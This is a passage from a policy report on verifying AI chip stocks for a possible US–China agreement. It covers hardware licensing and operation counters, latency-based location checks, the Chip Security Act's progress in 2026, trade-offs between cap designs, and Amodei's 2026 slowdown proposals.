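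Future chips could automate some of the inspectors' work. Under one design, a chip would need a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time. If the licence expired, the chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Other designs would count the operations a chip performs, or require several governments to approve a large training run before it could start.

Most of this hardware does not exist yet. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and found that those an international treaty needs most are generally the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in operation counting would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so governments would have to wait five and a half to eight years in total.

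The last four years of that estimate depend on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones, and a production cap would slow this. If the stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year, chips without the new security features will make up only about 2 per cent of it after four years. If a cap instead allows new chips only as replacements for the 4 per cent that fail each year, old chips would still make up 85 per cent of the stock after four years and two thirds after ten. Security features would therefore spread most slowly under the kind of agreement that relies on them most. Even in a growing market, most old chips would keep working, and their owners could still combine them in a hidden cluster.

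Engineers could add some features to existing chips. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Ansari points out that these are for debugging and accessible to software, so an owner might tamper with them. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could retrofit old chips within one to two years, but only if inspectors already know where the chips are, so a retrofit can't replace a baseline.

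The political objection is that such features would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, the power to switch off other countries' computers. Several researchers have proposed requiring a group of governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, though Ansari finds no detailed design for this. A state might also try to defeat the features in its own chips. Ansari thinks that a well-equipped laboratory could do so, but that modifying thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic. A secret flaw inserted at the factory would be more worrying, because it would affect every chip made there.

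### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Software could help with existing chips much sooner. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random message, and the chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. According to Ansari, H100s already have hardware that could support this, and a few dozen servers would be enough. Setting up and running the system for several years might cost less than $1 million.

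For a baseline, the most useful result of a location check would be a list of chips that don't reply. Suppose Nvidia's records show a million chips in a country and 900,000 of them reply from roughly where they should be. Inspectors would then have 100,000 serial numbers to ask about. Some of those chips would be broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet for security reasons, and some might be hidden. The check can't show which are which, or whether a chip in a permitted country is in a declared data centre or a secret one nearby.

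Owners would have to install the software, and anyone hiding chips would not do so. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with important security updates, which would encourage companies and individuals to install it but would have little effect on a government. They treat these checks as a supplement to inspections.

The American debate about location checks is mainly about smuggling. US policymakers increasingly see these checks as a good way to detect it, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the main bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links its progress to the Supermicro indictment a week earlier.

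As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills due to go into the Senate's version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and reports that the defence bill's text could appear within days.

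The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would do little to help establish a baseline. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would take effect up to a year after the bill became law and would apply to advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, or, apparently, chips already abroad that don't change hands. An old chip could come under the law if its owner resold it.

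The Commerce Department would also choose the method, which need not be a location signal. Periodic inspections would be enough, but Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

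### What each side would give up

Even if both governments trusted the count, they would have to agree on how to use it. The table uses the earlier estimates of 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, and does not account for chip failures.

| Rule | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 14.4 | 2.0 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Both scrap half | 7.2 | 1.0 | 7.2 to 1 |
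| Each adds 1 million a year for five years | 19.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Neither may hold more than 5 million | 5.0 | Up to 5.0 | 1 to 1 if China catches up |

A production freeze would preserve the American lead, giving China much the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had for refusing a cutoff in fissile material production. Equal ceilings would remove the lead, but American companies would have to give up 9.4 million H100-equivalents, worth about $280 billion at $30,000 each, while China could keep all its chips and buy more. Under equal annual additions, neither country would have to scrap chips and the gap would narrow in relative terms, but the United States would still be 12.4 million H100-equivalents ahead.

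The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids some of this by limiting the size of training runs instead of the number of chips. Both countries would face the same limit, and neither would have to scrap working chips. The United States could still serve more users with its larger stock, but it could no longer use that stock to train better models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among their plan's drawbacks.

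American AI companies have been asking for the opposite. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in 2026 that stronger controls on chips and on the copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but wrote that this could happen without sacrificing the American lead. In the essay, he asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). For Beijing, this is worse than a freeze, because China's purchases would stop while American companies kept buying.

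### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Most prominent proposals to slow AI in 2026 leave existing chips alone. An exception is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which depends on the United States and China finding nearly all existing chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development. None is a chip register or a limit on how many chips a company may hold. Amodei also rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

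The speed limit would restrict what developers do with a new model. Amodei proposes legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the main training of its own next model by at least six weeks. If the world's stock of AI chips is about 40 million H100-equivalents and still growing 2.6 times a year, it will increase by more than 4 million in those six weeks.

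A law of this kind can work without a baseline as long as it applies to a few well-known companies that let evaluators in. The lack of a baseline becomes a problem under the international agreement that Amodei's September essay proposes as a later step, because a foreign government could train models on chips that no evaluator has seen. Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be hard. His requests for action against smuggling and remote access, which Stan describes, concern existing chips but are meant to keep computing power from China.

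Employees of AI companies came closer to addressing the problem in July, when they asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that such tools would let the two countries slow down together without having to trust each other. In a response to the employees' letter, IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. IFP also recommends that Congress ensure companies can build data centres in America, which would add to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to count.
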